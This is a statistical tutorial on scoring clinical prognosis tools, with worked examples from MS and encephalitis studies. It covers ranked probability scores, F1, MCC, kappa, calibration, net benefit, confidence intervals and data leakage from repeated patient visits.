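Common scores for probabilities ignore the order of the grades. Log loss, which many developers use to train models, depends only on the probability that the tool gave to the grade that occurred, as Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes*. Suppose a patient turns out to have grade 3, and two tools had made these forecasts:

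| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Log loss | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast X** | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| **Forecast Y** | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.97 |

X and Y both assigned a probability of 40% to the correct grade, so their log loss is the same. But X put most of the remaining probability next to the correct grade, while Y put most of it at the opposite end of the scale.

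The ranked probability score captures the difference by using cumulative probabilities. For forecast X, the probability of grade 0 is 0, of grade 1 or lower 0.1, and of grade 2 or lower 0.6. The patient had grade 3, so the correct value for each was 0. The score adds the squared errors: 0² + 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37. For Y, the cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the score is 0.97. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Some researchers divide the total by the number of cut-offs, here three, so published values need checking for this before they are compared.

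Each squared error is a Brier score, the standard score for a yes-or-no forecast. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, class the Brier score as a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The ranked probability score inherits this property, so it does not reward a tool for predicting a middle grade when the outcome is likely to be at one extreme or the other. If a patient is equally likely to end up at grade 0 or grade 3, any single-grade forecast from 0 to 3 has an expected absolute error of 1.5. A forecast of 50% for each extreme has an expected ranked probability score of 0.75.

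When a tool gives 100% to one grade, the ranked probability score equals the absolute error in grades, so researchers can compare tools that give probabilities with tools that give only a grade. They also need a baseline, because the score depends on how varied the patients are. For four equally common grades, a forecast of 25% for each grade scores 0.625 on average. Tool A, scored as if it gave 100% to each of its answers, averages 0.30, while Tool B averages 0.90, which is worse than the baseline.

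The score still weights every cut-off equally, so on the EDSS it has the same problem with unequal steps as linear kappa. Researchers can instead give more weight to the cut-off for needing a cane than to one for a minor sign on examination. As long as they fix the weights in advance, reporting honest probabilities still gives the best expected score.

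## Accuracy measures when one outcome is rare

Many events that prognosis tools forecast are rare within the forecast period, so a tool that never predicts them can look accurate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 hypothetical cases, 100 of which have the condition. A rule that always answers "no" finds none of the 100 but has an accuracy of 99.0%, which is higher than the 94.9% of a screening model that finds 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms.

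Predicting the more common outcome for every patient gives an accuracy equal to the share of patients who have that outcome. Any published accuracy should be compared with that baseline, which doctors' forecasts do not always beat.

### Four doctors, a model and 106 patients

*Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for people in hospital with encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) or meningitis (inflammation of the membranes around it). These illnesses are usually acute, but the study is useful here because doctors forecast the same outcome for the same patients. The model combined brain scans with vital signs, laboratory results and other clinical data. The reference standard was the patient's score at discharge on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Scores of 0 to 2 counted as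 a good prognosis and 3 or more as a poor one.

The test group was 106 patients who were admitted to the same South Korean hospital after the training period. The model's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.0% for a senior neurologist, 73.6% for a junior neurologist and 67.0% for a neuroradiologist. The paper gives two different accuracies for the fourth doctor, a paediatrician.

The paper does not report the counts behind these figures, but only one split of the 106 patients fits the published rates, with 83 in the larger class and 23 in the smaller. Putting every patient in the larger class would therefore be right for 78.3% of them (calculated). That is more accurate than the junior neurologist and the neuroradiologist, and as accurate as a version of the model that used only the scans.

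The published rates treat the larger class as positive, and that class is presumably the patients with a good outcome. But according to the abstract, 31 of the 106 patients had a poor outcome, which would leave 75 with a good one, and those counts cannot produce the published rates. If 31 is correct, guessing a good outcome for every patient scores 70.8%, slightly below the junior neurologist's 73.6%. Either way, the neurologist's accuracy is close to what a person could achieve without looking at the patients.

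### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Several measures make a constant guess look as poor as it is, at least under some conditions.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A tool that predicts the same outcome for every patient gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it always scores 50%.

**F1** combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call recall and precision. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

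F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

**The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)** is the ordinary correlation between predictions and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP, TN, FP and FN are the four counts in the two-by-two table. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. It is undefined when every prediction is the same, because the denominator is 0.

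The table applies these measures to the hospital study. The paper reports the accuracies and the F1 scores with the larger class as positive. The other figures follow from the reconstructed counts.

| | Accuracy | Right in larger class (of 83) | Right in smaller class (of 23) | Balanced accuracy | F1, larger class positive | F1, smaller class positive | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
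| **Model** | 88.7% | 78 | 16 | 81.8% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Senior neurologist** | 83.0% | 74 | 14 | 75.0% | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Junior neurologist** | 73.6% | 66 | 12 | 65.8% | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Neuroradiologist** | 67.0% | 56 | 15 | 66.3% | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| **Constant guess** | 78.3% | 83 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.88 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |

When the larger class is treated as positive, the constant guess has an F1 of 0.88, almost as high as the senior neurologist's 0.89. When the smaller class is treated as positive, the constant guess scores 0 and the neurologist scores 0.61. Readers therefore can't interpret an F1 score unless the paper names the positive class. MCC and kappa stay the same when the classes are swapped, so they don't have this problem.

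Choi and colleagues appear to have switched the positive class between two analyses. For all 106 patients, the model has an F1 of 0.93. In a separate analysis of viral infections, which seems to count scans instead of patients, its accuracy is higher, at 93.8%, but its F1 is lower, at 0.84. The viral accuracy and F1 are consistent with each other only if the smaller class is positive. With the larger class as positive, the F1 would be about 0.96 (calculated). A reader who compared 0.84 with 0.93 would wrongly conclude that the model did worse on viral infections.

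The neuroradiologist had the lowest accuracy of the three doctors but correctly identified 15 of the 23 patients in the smaller class, one more than the senior neurologist. If these are the patients with poor outcomes, the neuroradiologist was just more willing to predict a poor outcome, and did so wrongly for 27 patients, compared with nine for the senior neurologist. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it favours doctors who are cautious about predicting the rarer outcome.

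### The doctors with the model's help

A week later, the doctors repeated their forecasts with the model's predictions in front of them. Accuracy rose to 86.8% for the senior neurologist, 83.0% for the junior neurologist and 72.6% for the neuroradiologist. The corresponding kappas are 0.61, 0.53 and 0.29 (calculated). All three still did worse than the model alone.

The junior neurologist gained most, recognising 16 patients in the smaller class instead of 12. The neuroradiologist also improved overall, but got eight more patients right in the larger class and two fewer in the smaller one. Choi and colleagues want early forecasts so that hospitals can direct intensive care to patients likely to do badly. For that purpose, the model may have made the neuroradiologist slightly worse, although a change of two patients could easily be chance.

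The study also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the model, because the doctors had already seen the same patients' data once and no comparison group repeated the task without help.

### Which measures change with prevalence

Suppose a tool correctly identifies 80% of patients with an outcome and 90% of those without it, wherever doctors use the tool. The table shows its scores at three levels of prevalence.

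| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 85.0% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 88.9% | 47.1% | 7.5% |
| **F1** | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| **MCC** | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| **Kappa** | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the size of each class. As the outcome becomes rarer, accuracy therefore approaches specificity, and it rises if specificity is higher than sensitivity. The positive predictive value falls, because nearly all patients do not have the outcome and even a 10% false-positive rate among them produces many false alarms.

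According to Prati and Johari, a measure based on the two-by-two table is unaffected by prevalence when it depends only on sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is therefore unaffected, while F1, MCC and kappa change with prevalence.

That stability is useful for comparing tools across hospitals, but it hides how often a flag is wrong when the outcome is rare. At 1% prevalence, more than nine in ten of this tool's flags are false alarms, yet its balanced accuracy is still 85%. The assumption behind the table can also fail, as it did when the Swedish decision tree labelled too many Canadian patients secondary progressive. Balanced accuracy does not change when only the share of patients in each class changes, but it can change if the patients within each class are different or if neurologists define the classes differently.

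The F1 formula also leaves out true negatives. Baygin and colleagues take a table with 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and raise the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.90, while MCC rises from −0.10 to 0.90. Leaving out true negatives makes sense for a search engine, where the number of irrelevant pages it excluded doesn't matter, but in medicine a true negative is often a patient who avoided an unnecessary treatment.

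### AUC and precision-recall curves

All the measures so far require a yes-or-no prediction. If a tool gives a probability, researchers can instead test how well it ranks patients. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

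A precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every cut-off. For random scores, the area under this curve is roughly the prevalence. In one of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, the AUC is 0.87 whether 50% or 1% of cases have the outcome, but the precision-recall area falls from 0.88 at 50% prevalence to 0.35 at 1%. That is still far better than the roughly 0.01 expected from random scores.

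Two tools can also have similar AUCs but very different precision-recall areas. For viral infections, the scan-only version of the hospital model had an AUC of 0.87 and a precision-recall area of 0.75, while the version that used only clinical data had an AUC of 0.84 and a precision-recall area of 0.48. False alarms among the highest-scoring cases lower the precision-recall area sharply but affect the AUC less, so the clinical version probably had more of them.

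Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the precision-recall area for rare outcomes. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, consider it informative when negative cases dominate and false positives matter. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against it. They argue that the AUC is not misleading for rare outcomes, because it measures only ranking and was never meant to show how many alarms are false. In their view, researchers who switch measures because an outcome is rare confuse how common the outcome is with how much harm each kind of error does.

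Van Calster and colleagues make the stronger argument when a tool will guide a decision. A doctor uses one cut-off, so the positive predictive value and sensitivity at that cut-off are more informative than an average that includes cut-offs nobody will use. Still, the viral example shows that the precision-recall area can reveal a difference between two tools that is barely visible in their AUCs.

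### Calibration

A tool can rank patients well and still give every one of them the wrong probability. Baygin and colleagues took a set of well-calibrated forecasts and made two distorted copies, the first by halving the log odds and the second by doubling them. A patient with a true risk of 20% would get a forecast of 33% from the first copy and 6% from the second. Both distortions keep the patients in the same order and each forecast on the same side of 50%, so all three versions have an AUC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 76.9%.

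Researchers can check calibration at several levels. The simplest check compares the number of events that occurred with the number the tool predicted. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women whose data were not used to build the model, the AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

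The calibration slope measures whether the forecasts are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Baygin and colleagues' original had a slope of 1.04, while the doubled copy had a slope of 0.52 and the halved copy 2.08. The most informative check is a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency of the outcome at each level of predicted risk. A single number may not show that a tool overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones.

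### Decision thresholds and net benefit

Calibration matters because doctors act on probabilities. Suppose neurologists agree that an MS drug with serious side effects is worth giving to patients with at least a 10% risk of reaching EDSS 6 within three years. By choosing this threshold, they accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needed the drug, which means they consider failing to treat one such patient nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

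Two imaginary tools, F and G, sort 100 patients into the same three groups:

| Patients in group | Reached EDSS 6 | Tool F's forecast | Tool G's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 30 | 6 | 20% | 8% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 35% |

Tool F is perfectly calibrated, and Tool G's forecasts are too low. Both rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUC of 0.825. But the middle group's forecast is above the 10% threshold with Tool F and below it with Tool G.

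Net benefit turns the neurologists' judgement about harms into a score. With t as the threshold and N as the number of patients:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9. With Tool F, clinicians treat 50 of the 100 patients, including 18 who need treatment, so the tool's net benefit is 0.18 − 0.32 / 9 = 0.144. This equals the net benefit of treating 14.4 of every 100 patients correctly and none needlessly. A tool is useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating no one.

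| | Patients treated | Needed treatment | Treated needlessly | Net benefit | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool F** | 50 | 18 | 32 | 0.144 | 66% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| **Tool G** | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.111 | 84% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Treat everyone** | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.111 | 20% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| **Treat no one** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tool G has higher accuracy, kappa and F1 than Tool F, but it is no better than giving the drug to everyone. It leads to 24 fewer needless treatments than Tool F but misses six more patients who needed the drug. When one missed patient counts as much as nine needless treatments, 24 needless treatments are only as bad as about 2.7 missed patients.

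The result depends on the threshold. At 30%, both tools would select the same 20 patients and have the same net benefit, 0.086. Researchers therefore often draw a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the thresholds that doctors and patients might reasonably choose. For ADNEX, clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the medical consequences rather than on a search of the data for the best statistical score. In a scenario from Baygin and colleagues, a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Of five thresholds applied to the same forecasts, the one chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1 in new cases but also the highest cost, more than 70% above the lowest.

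### The case against kappa and F1

Van Calster and colleagues apply two tests to 32 measures for tools that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The first is whether the measure is proper, as the Brier score is, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. The second is whether it keeps statistical performance separate from the value of decisions or explicitly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures pass both tests, and only F1 fails both.

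*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) and its earlier, unpublished version recommend four things for every validation study: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. The earlier version treats sensitivity with specificity, or the two predictive values together, as optional description. It advises against accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, MCC and kappa.

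The demonstration uses an invented population in which every person's true risk is known, so one model can be exactly right. About 30% of people have the event. The other models distort the true probabilities in ten ways, and all the models were scored on 2,000 samples of 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50%, the true model had an average kappa of 0.285 and an average F1 of 0.437. A model that overstated everyone's risk scored higher on both, with a kappa of 0.328 and an F1 of 0.561.

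This distortion raises a true risk of 32% to a forecast of 50% (calculated), so with a 50% cut-off the distorted model predicts "yes" for everyone with a true risk above 32%. Here, that gives a better kappa than predicting "yes" only for those with a true risk above 50%. The gap in kappa was much wider at a threshold of 10%, where the true model reached 0.088 and one distorted model reached 0.336, even though the distorted model's net benefit was lower (0.161 against 0.231).

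The same thing happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's forecasts, which had been too low, to match the observed frequency of cancer. At the 10% threshold, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, kappa from 0.59 to 0.39 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76. The correction moved more women above the threshold, which added about 13 detected cancers and 105 false alarms (calculated). This is close to the nine false alarms per detected cancer that a 10% threshold treats as an even trade, so net benefit hardly changed, from 0.443 to 0.444.

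The differences in kappa in these comparisons depend on the cut-off. If researchers chose the best cut-off for each model separately, the true model and the overstated one would have the same kappa, because they rank people identically. The error in the overstated model's probabilities would then not affect kappa. Kappa is therefore a reasonable measure of how closely a tool's labels match a neurologist's, but a poor basis for choosing between tools whose probabilities will decide who gets treated.

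### When a tool gives only a category

Much of this guidance assumes that a tool produces probabilities and that somebody can see them. McKinney and colleagues argue that when users receive only a yes or a no, measures based on categories should take precedence over the AUC, and researchers should fix the cut-off in advance. This is sensible because a neurologist who sees only "secondary progressive" on a screen cannot benefit from how well the tool ranks patients, or choose a different cut-off for a patient who fears side effects more than disability.

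Measures based on categories are also the only way to compare a tool with doctors who give categories, as in the hospital study. Net benefit can still be calculated, because it needs only the counts and a threshold. Suppose the smaller class in that study is patients with poor outcomes, and the hospital would give extra monitoring to anyone with at least a 10% risk of a poor outcome. The net benefit is then 0.146 for the model's categories, 0.130 for monitoring everyone, 0.123 for the senior neurologist, 0.113 for the neuroradiologist and 0.095 for the junior neurologist (all calculated). Of these, only the model's categories do better than monitoring everyone. The neuroradiologist ranks above the junior neurologist, the reverse of their order by accuracy.

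If monitoring were more burdensome and the threshold were 20%, the senior neurologist would score 0.111 and monitoring everyone would score 0.021. Whether the senior neurologist's forecasts are worth having therefore depends on how burdensome we judge monitoring to be, which no accuracy figure reflects. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who might have answered differently if someone had told them which threshold to use.

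### One score for three levels of disability

A single score can hide even more when there are more than two categories. In *Neural networks to estimate multiple sclerosis disability and predict progression*, Affinito, Moccia and colleagues (2025) estimated patients' EDSS scores from hospital, prescription and outpatient records in the Italian region of Campania. Administrative databases don't contain these scores, so estimates could help a health service with planning. The network assigned each patient to one of three classes: 3.0 or below, 3.5 to 5.5, and 6.0 or above. The reference standard was neurologists' scores for patients at one MS centre in Naples.

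The Italian network had an accuracy of 0.68, recall of 0.69 and F1 of 0.67. It did best in the two higher classes and worst in the lowest, but the figures for each class appear only in the supplement. Affinito and colleagues mention a German tool with an F1 of 0.68 that was most sensitive for mild disability and least sensitive for moderate. Although the two F1 scores are nearly identical, a planner counting people with mild MS would want the German tool, and one estimating the need for care in moderate MS might want the Italian one.

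It is also hard to tell how far the accuracy of 0.68 exceeds that of a constant guess, because the main paper does not give the mix of classes in the test set. When the network classified the whole region's patients, it put 62% of them in the middle class. If the test patients had the same mix, always answering "middle" would have an accuracy of 0.62. The recall of 0.69 is more reassuring. It is probably the plain average of the three classes' sensitivities, since an average weighted by class size would equal the accuracy exactly. A constant guess would score 0.33 on the plain average.

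The network's weakness in the lowest class may have distorted the estimated distribution of disability in Campania. It put only 9% of patients at 3.0 or below. In the Swedish register, at least half of the relapsing-remitting patients, and so at least a third of all patients, scored 1.5 or lower. Campania is unlikely to differ that much, so the network probably misclassified many people with mild disability into the middle class.

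Affinito and colleagues built a separate model to forecast when patients would move between classes, and its concordance index was 0.92. This index, which extends the AUC to the timing of events, is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk progressed sooner. It measures performance on a different task from the 0.68, so it does not offset that lower figure. The classification network also identified which patients had reached EDSS 6.0, so some of the "progression" seems to be a change in that network's estimates, which the second model forecast from similar records. Such a change would be easier to predict than a change in a neurologist's score.

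Good ranking also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. The model projected that the share of patients at EDSS 6.0 or above would rise from 30% in 2021 to 71% in 2026, which is remarkably fast for a disease that usually takes decades to reach that stage. On average, predicted and observed progression agreed closely in the test data, but those data ended in 2021. Affinito and colleagues urge caution because newer drugs may slow progression. Neurologists' scores from 2026 would show whether the projection was close.

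## Small test sets and repeated visits by the same patients

All of these scores are estimates from a sample. If researchers tested the same tool on another 100 patients, its accuracy and kappa would differ, sometimes enough to change the conclusion. Many MS studies also count several visits by each patient as separate cases, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

### Confidence intervals for accuracy

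A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance in which patients were sampled could have affected a score. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the method's coverage.

The simplest method is the Wald interval, where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of patients:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

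For 85 correct predictions out of 100, the 95% Wald interval for accuracy runs from 78% to 92%. The method fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a tool is right about all 20 patients in a group, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the tool could never make a mistake.

The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true accuracies could plausibly have produced the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

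(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for accuracy is 84% to 100% when 20 out of 20 predictions are correct, and 77% to 91% when 85 out of 100 are correct. An accuracy of 85% in 100 patients is therefore compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about one patient in 11 to nearly one in four.

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients. With 340 correct out of 400, the interval is 81% to 88%. Sensitivity is less certain than accuracy because it uses only the patients who have the outcome. If 17 of 100 patients have secondary progressive MS and a tool finds 12 of them, its sensitivity is 71%, with an interval of 47% to 87%.

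### Confidence intervals for kappa

An approximate standard error for Cohen's kappa is:

√(po(1 − po) / (n(1 − pe)²))

The approximate standard error of kappa is the standard error of the observed agreement, po, divided by 1 − pe, where pe is the agreement expected by chance. When pe is high, a small error in po therefore becomes a large error in kappa.

The three neurologists who reviewed 100 Swedish records agreed with the register on 84.3% of them on average, and chance alone would produce 68.8% agreement. If we treat that average as one rater's result, kappa is 0.50 and its standard error is √(0.843 × 0.157 / (100 × 0.312²)) = 0.117. The 95% interval is about 0.27 to 0.73, which runs from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. About 520 records would narrow it to ±0.10. By the same formula, the Swedish decision tree's kappa of 0.75 in 14,387 patients is uncertain by only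 about 0.01.

### Where the formula and the bootstrap fail

The formula treats chance agreement as a known number and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Both assumptions fail when a category is rare. Suppose a tool and a neurologist each label two of 100 patients as secondary progressive, but only one patient gets that label from both. Kappa is 0.49, and the formula gives an interval of −0.21 to 1.19, although kappa cannot exceed 1.

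The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for kappa without assuming a normal distribution. A computer draws 100 patients at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this perhaps 2,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* found in simulations that this worked well for Fleiss' kappa, while intervals from the usual formula contained the true kappa far too rarely because the formula's standard error is correct only when the true kappa is 0.

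But the bootstrap can only resample patients already in the test set. In the example, about 37% of the resamples leave out the one patient whom both raters called secondary progressive. Kappa is then 0 or slightly negative, or undefined if the two disputed patients are missing as well. Another 8% or so include that patient but neither of the disputed ones, and kappa is 1. The interval runs from roughly 0 to 1, so the study provides almost no information about agreement on progression.

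That interval at least reflects the uncertainty. A sample with no disagreements is more misleading, because the formula and the bootstrap then both give an interval of 1 to 1. If the raters disagree on 2% of all patients, then 13% of samples of 100 will contain no disagreements. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals for Pairwise Agreement* describes the same problem with another agreement coefficient, for which small samples often contain no mismatches when agreement is nearly perfect, and so give zero-width intervals that exclude the true value.

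A common way to correct confidence intervals from small samples is to add a small imaginary count to the data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this for bootstrap intervals when the sample is small and the score is high. The correction does not always work. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) compared the weighted kappas of two diagnostic tests used on the same patients and found that intervals could fail with 25 to 50 patients. Adding 0.5 to each count fixed one interval for the ratio of the two kappas, but the intervals for their difference still failed. With so few patients, it is better to publish the table of counts without claiming that either test is superior.

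### Comparing a tool and a clinician on the same patients

When a tool and a neurologist judge the same patients, their scores tend to be correlated because some patients are easy for both. Treating the scores as coming from separate groups discards this information. McNemar's test uses only the patients that one judged correctly and the other judged incorrectly.

Suppose both forecast whether 100 patients will reach EDSS 6, and researchers later learn the outcomes:

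| | Neurologist right | Neurologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 75 | 10 |
| **Tool wrong** | 5 | 10 |

The tool has an accuracy of 85% and the neurologist 80%. In 15 cases only one of them was right, the tool in 10 and the neurologist in 5. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the tool is better. The 5-point difference in accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about −2.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

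This test compares the number of patients only the model got right with the number only the clinician got right, and the two accuracies don't give those counts. In the South Korean hospital study, the model was correct for 94 of 106 patients and the senior neurologist for 88. If the model was right wherever the neurologist was, the counts are 6 and 0, and the P value is 0.03. If they never made the same mistake, the counts are 18 and 12, and the P value is 0.36. Researchers who compare a tool with a clinician should therefore publish the paired table.

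### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

A small study will usually find no significant difference between the tool and the clinician, even if one is much more accurate than the other. Suppose one is right and the other wrong on only five patients. Even if the same one is right all five times, the P value is 0.06. Recruiting fewer patients therefore makes a team more likely to be able to report that its tool "did not differ significantly from neurologists".

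Researchers need a non-inferiority test to show that a tool is about as good as a clinician. Before seeing any results, they set a margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. They calculate the confidence interval for the tool's accuracy minus the clinician's. If the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin, they can conclude that the tool is not unacceptably worse.

Suppose the tool and the neurologist are each right about 85 of 100 patients, and each is right about eight patients the other gets wrong. The difference in accuracy is 0, with an interval of −7.8 to 7.8 points. This satisfies a margin of 10 points but not one of 5. The study would need about 500 patients to have an 80% chance of satisfying the 5-point margin, assuming that the two are equally accurate and that one is right and the other wrong as often as in this example.

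The margin should reflect what patients would gain and lose. A clinic with no MS specialist might accept a few more errors to get an earlier forecast, but one with many specialists has little reason to. The margin must also be smaller than the clinician's advantage over a trivial rule. In the 100 Swedish records, labelling everyone relapsing-remitting would match the register 83% of the time, only a point or two below the specialists, so that rule could pass with a 5-point margin in a large enough study. Separate margins for sensitivity and specificity prevent this, because the rule finds no progressive patients.

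### 527 visits by 84 patients

*Collaboration between a human group and artificial intelligence can improve prediction* (Tacchella, Romano and colleagues, 2018), an early comparison of students and a machine-learning tool, has most of these problems. It used records of 527 visits by 84 people with MS at a hospital in Rome. All the patients had relapsing-remitting MS at those visits and later developed secondary progressive MS. The task was to predict whether this change would come within 180, 360 or 720 days of a visit, and it did for 65, 125 and 211 of the visits respectively.

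The tool was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The human forecasters were 42 medical students in their last two years of training. Each rated 50 of the records, so about four students saw each record. Tacchella and colleagues scored the predictions of single students, the average of two students per record, the average of all students who saw a record, and a hybrid of the students and the forest. The table gives the AUCs.

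| | 180 days | 360 days | 720 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single students** (average) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **Pairs of students** | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Student group** | 0.703 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| **Random forest** | 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.679 |
| **Hybrid** | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.696 |

Individual students did little better than chance, but averaging a few of them almost matched the forest. For each record, the hybrid gave more weight to whichever group, the students or the trees, agreed more among themselves. As the paper describes the calculation, unanimous "yes" and unanimous "no" predictions would get the same score, so the description probably leaves out a step.

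The students' AUCs varied most at 180 days, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.11 at 360 days and 0.10 at 720. Chance accounts for most of this spread and for its decline. A set of 50 records contained only about six changes within 180 days, and with so few, equally skilled students would have AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.12 by chance. The corresponding figures for 360 and 720 days are about 0.10 and 0.08 (all three chance figures are calculated). Tacchella and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the students agreed more about the long term, but small numbers are a simpler explanation.

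Patient selection also limits the result. Everyone in the study eventually became secondary progressive, so the AUCs measure only how well the forecasters judged when the change would come. A neurologist with a new patient also needs to know whether it will come.

### Why whole patients must stay together

To test the forest, Tacchella and colleagues removed all the visits by one patient. They built 50 training sets, each with one randomly chosen visit from each of the other 83 patients, and trained a forest on each set. They then averaged the 50 forests' forecasts for each of the removed patient's visits. They repeated this for all 84 patients.

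A random split of the 527 visits would have been easier but misleading. Suppose Anna visits the clinic in January, May and September and becomes secondary progressive in December. A random split might put her January and September visits in the training data, both labelled "changes within 360 days", and her May visit in the test data. Her age, EDSS and symptoms are nearly the same on all three dates, so the forest can classify the May visit correctly by matching it to the other two, even if it has learned nothing about MS that applies to other patients. It could not do this for a new patient, who would have no visits in the training data.

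This is leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the tool during training. Al-Shammri, Özdil and colleagues (2026) may provide an example in *Predicting multiple sclerosis prognosis using AI and machine learning*. They tried to classify the EDSS as low or high at 68 visits by 15 patients in Kuwait, using immune-system proteins in the blood and other data. The abstract reports a sensitivity and specificity of 92.6%, equivalent to 63 of 68 visits, "when patient ID was included". An ID number has no medical meaning, so it can help only if the same patient's other visits were in the training data. The methods section describes leaving out whole patients, as in the Rome study, and the discussion explains that sensitivity and specificity could not be estimated reliably that way. The 92.6% therefore seems to come from a different analysis and is best disregarded.

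### How much information 527 visits contain

Keeping each patient's visits together removes the leak, but 527 visits still contain less information than 527 separate patients would. If a tool misjudges one of Anna's visits, it will probably misjudge the next one too. The 211 visits with a change within 720 days represent at most 84 changes, because each patient changed phase once.

The design effect estimates how much information the repetition costs:

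design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the average number of visits per patient and r is the correlation between visits by the same patient. The Rome study had about 6.3 visits per patient (527 / 84). If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 5.3 × 0.5, or about 3.6, and the 527 visits carry about as much information as 145 independent observations. Confidence intervals should then be about 1.9 (√3.6) times as wide as those calculated by treating the visits as independent. A correlation of 0.2 would leave about 256 observations and one of 0.8 about 101. The paper does not report r, and the effective sample size is smaller still if some patients have many more visits than others.

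For the forest's AUC of 0.710 at 180 days, a standard formula gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.78 if all the visits are independent. With r at 0.5, the interval widens to roughly 0.58 to 0.84 (calculated). The design effect is only a rough guide for an AUC, so it is better to bootstrap patients instead of visits, drawing 84 patients with replacement and keeping all of each patient's visits.

Tacchella and colleagues used a bootstrap to test the hybrid's advantage and reported P < 0.001 against both the random forest and the student group. They describe the bootstrap only as random sampling of the dataset, so it may have sampled visits rather than patients. If so, it overstated the certainty of the advantage, because repeated visits by the same patient are not independent.

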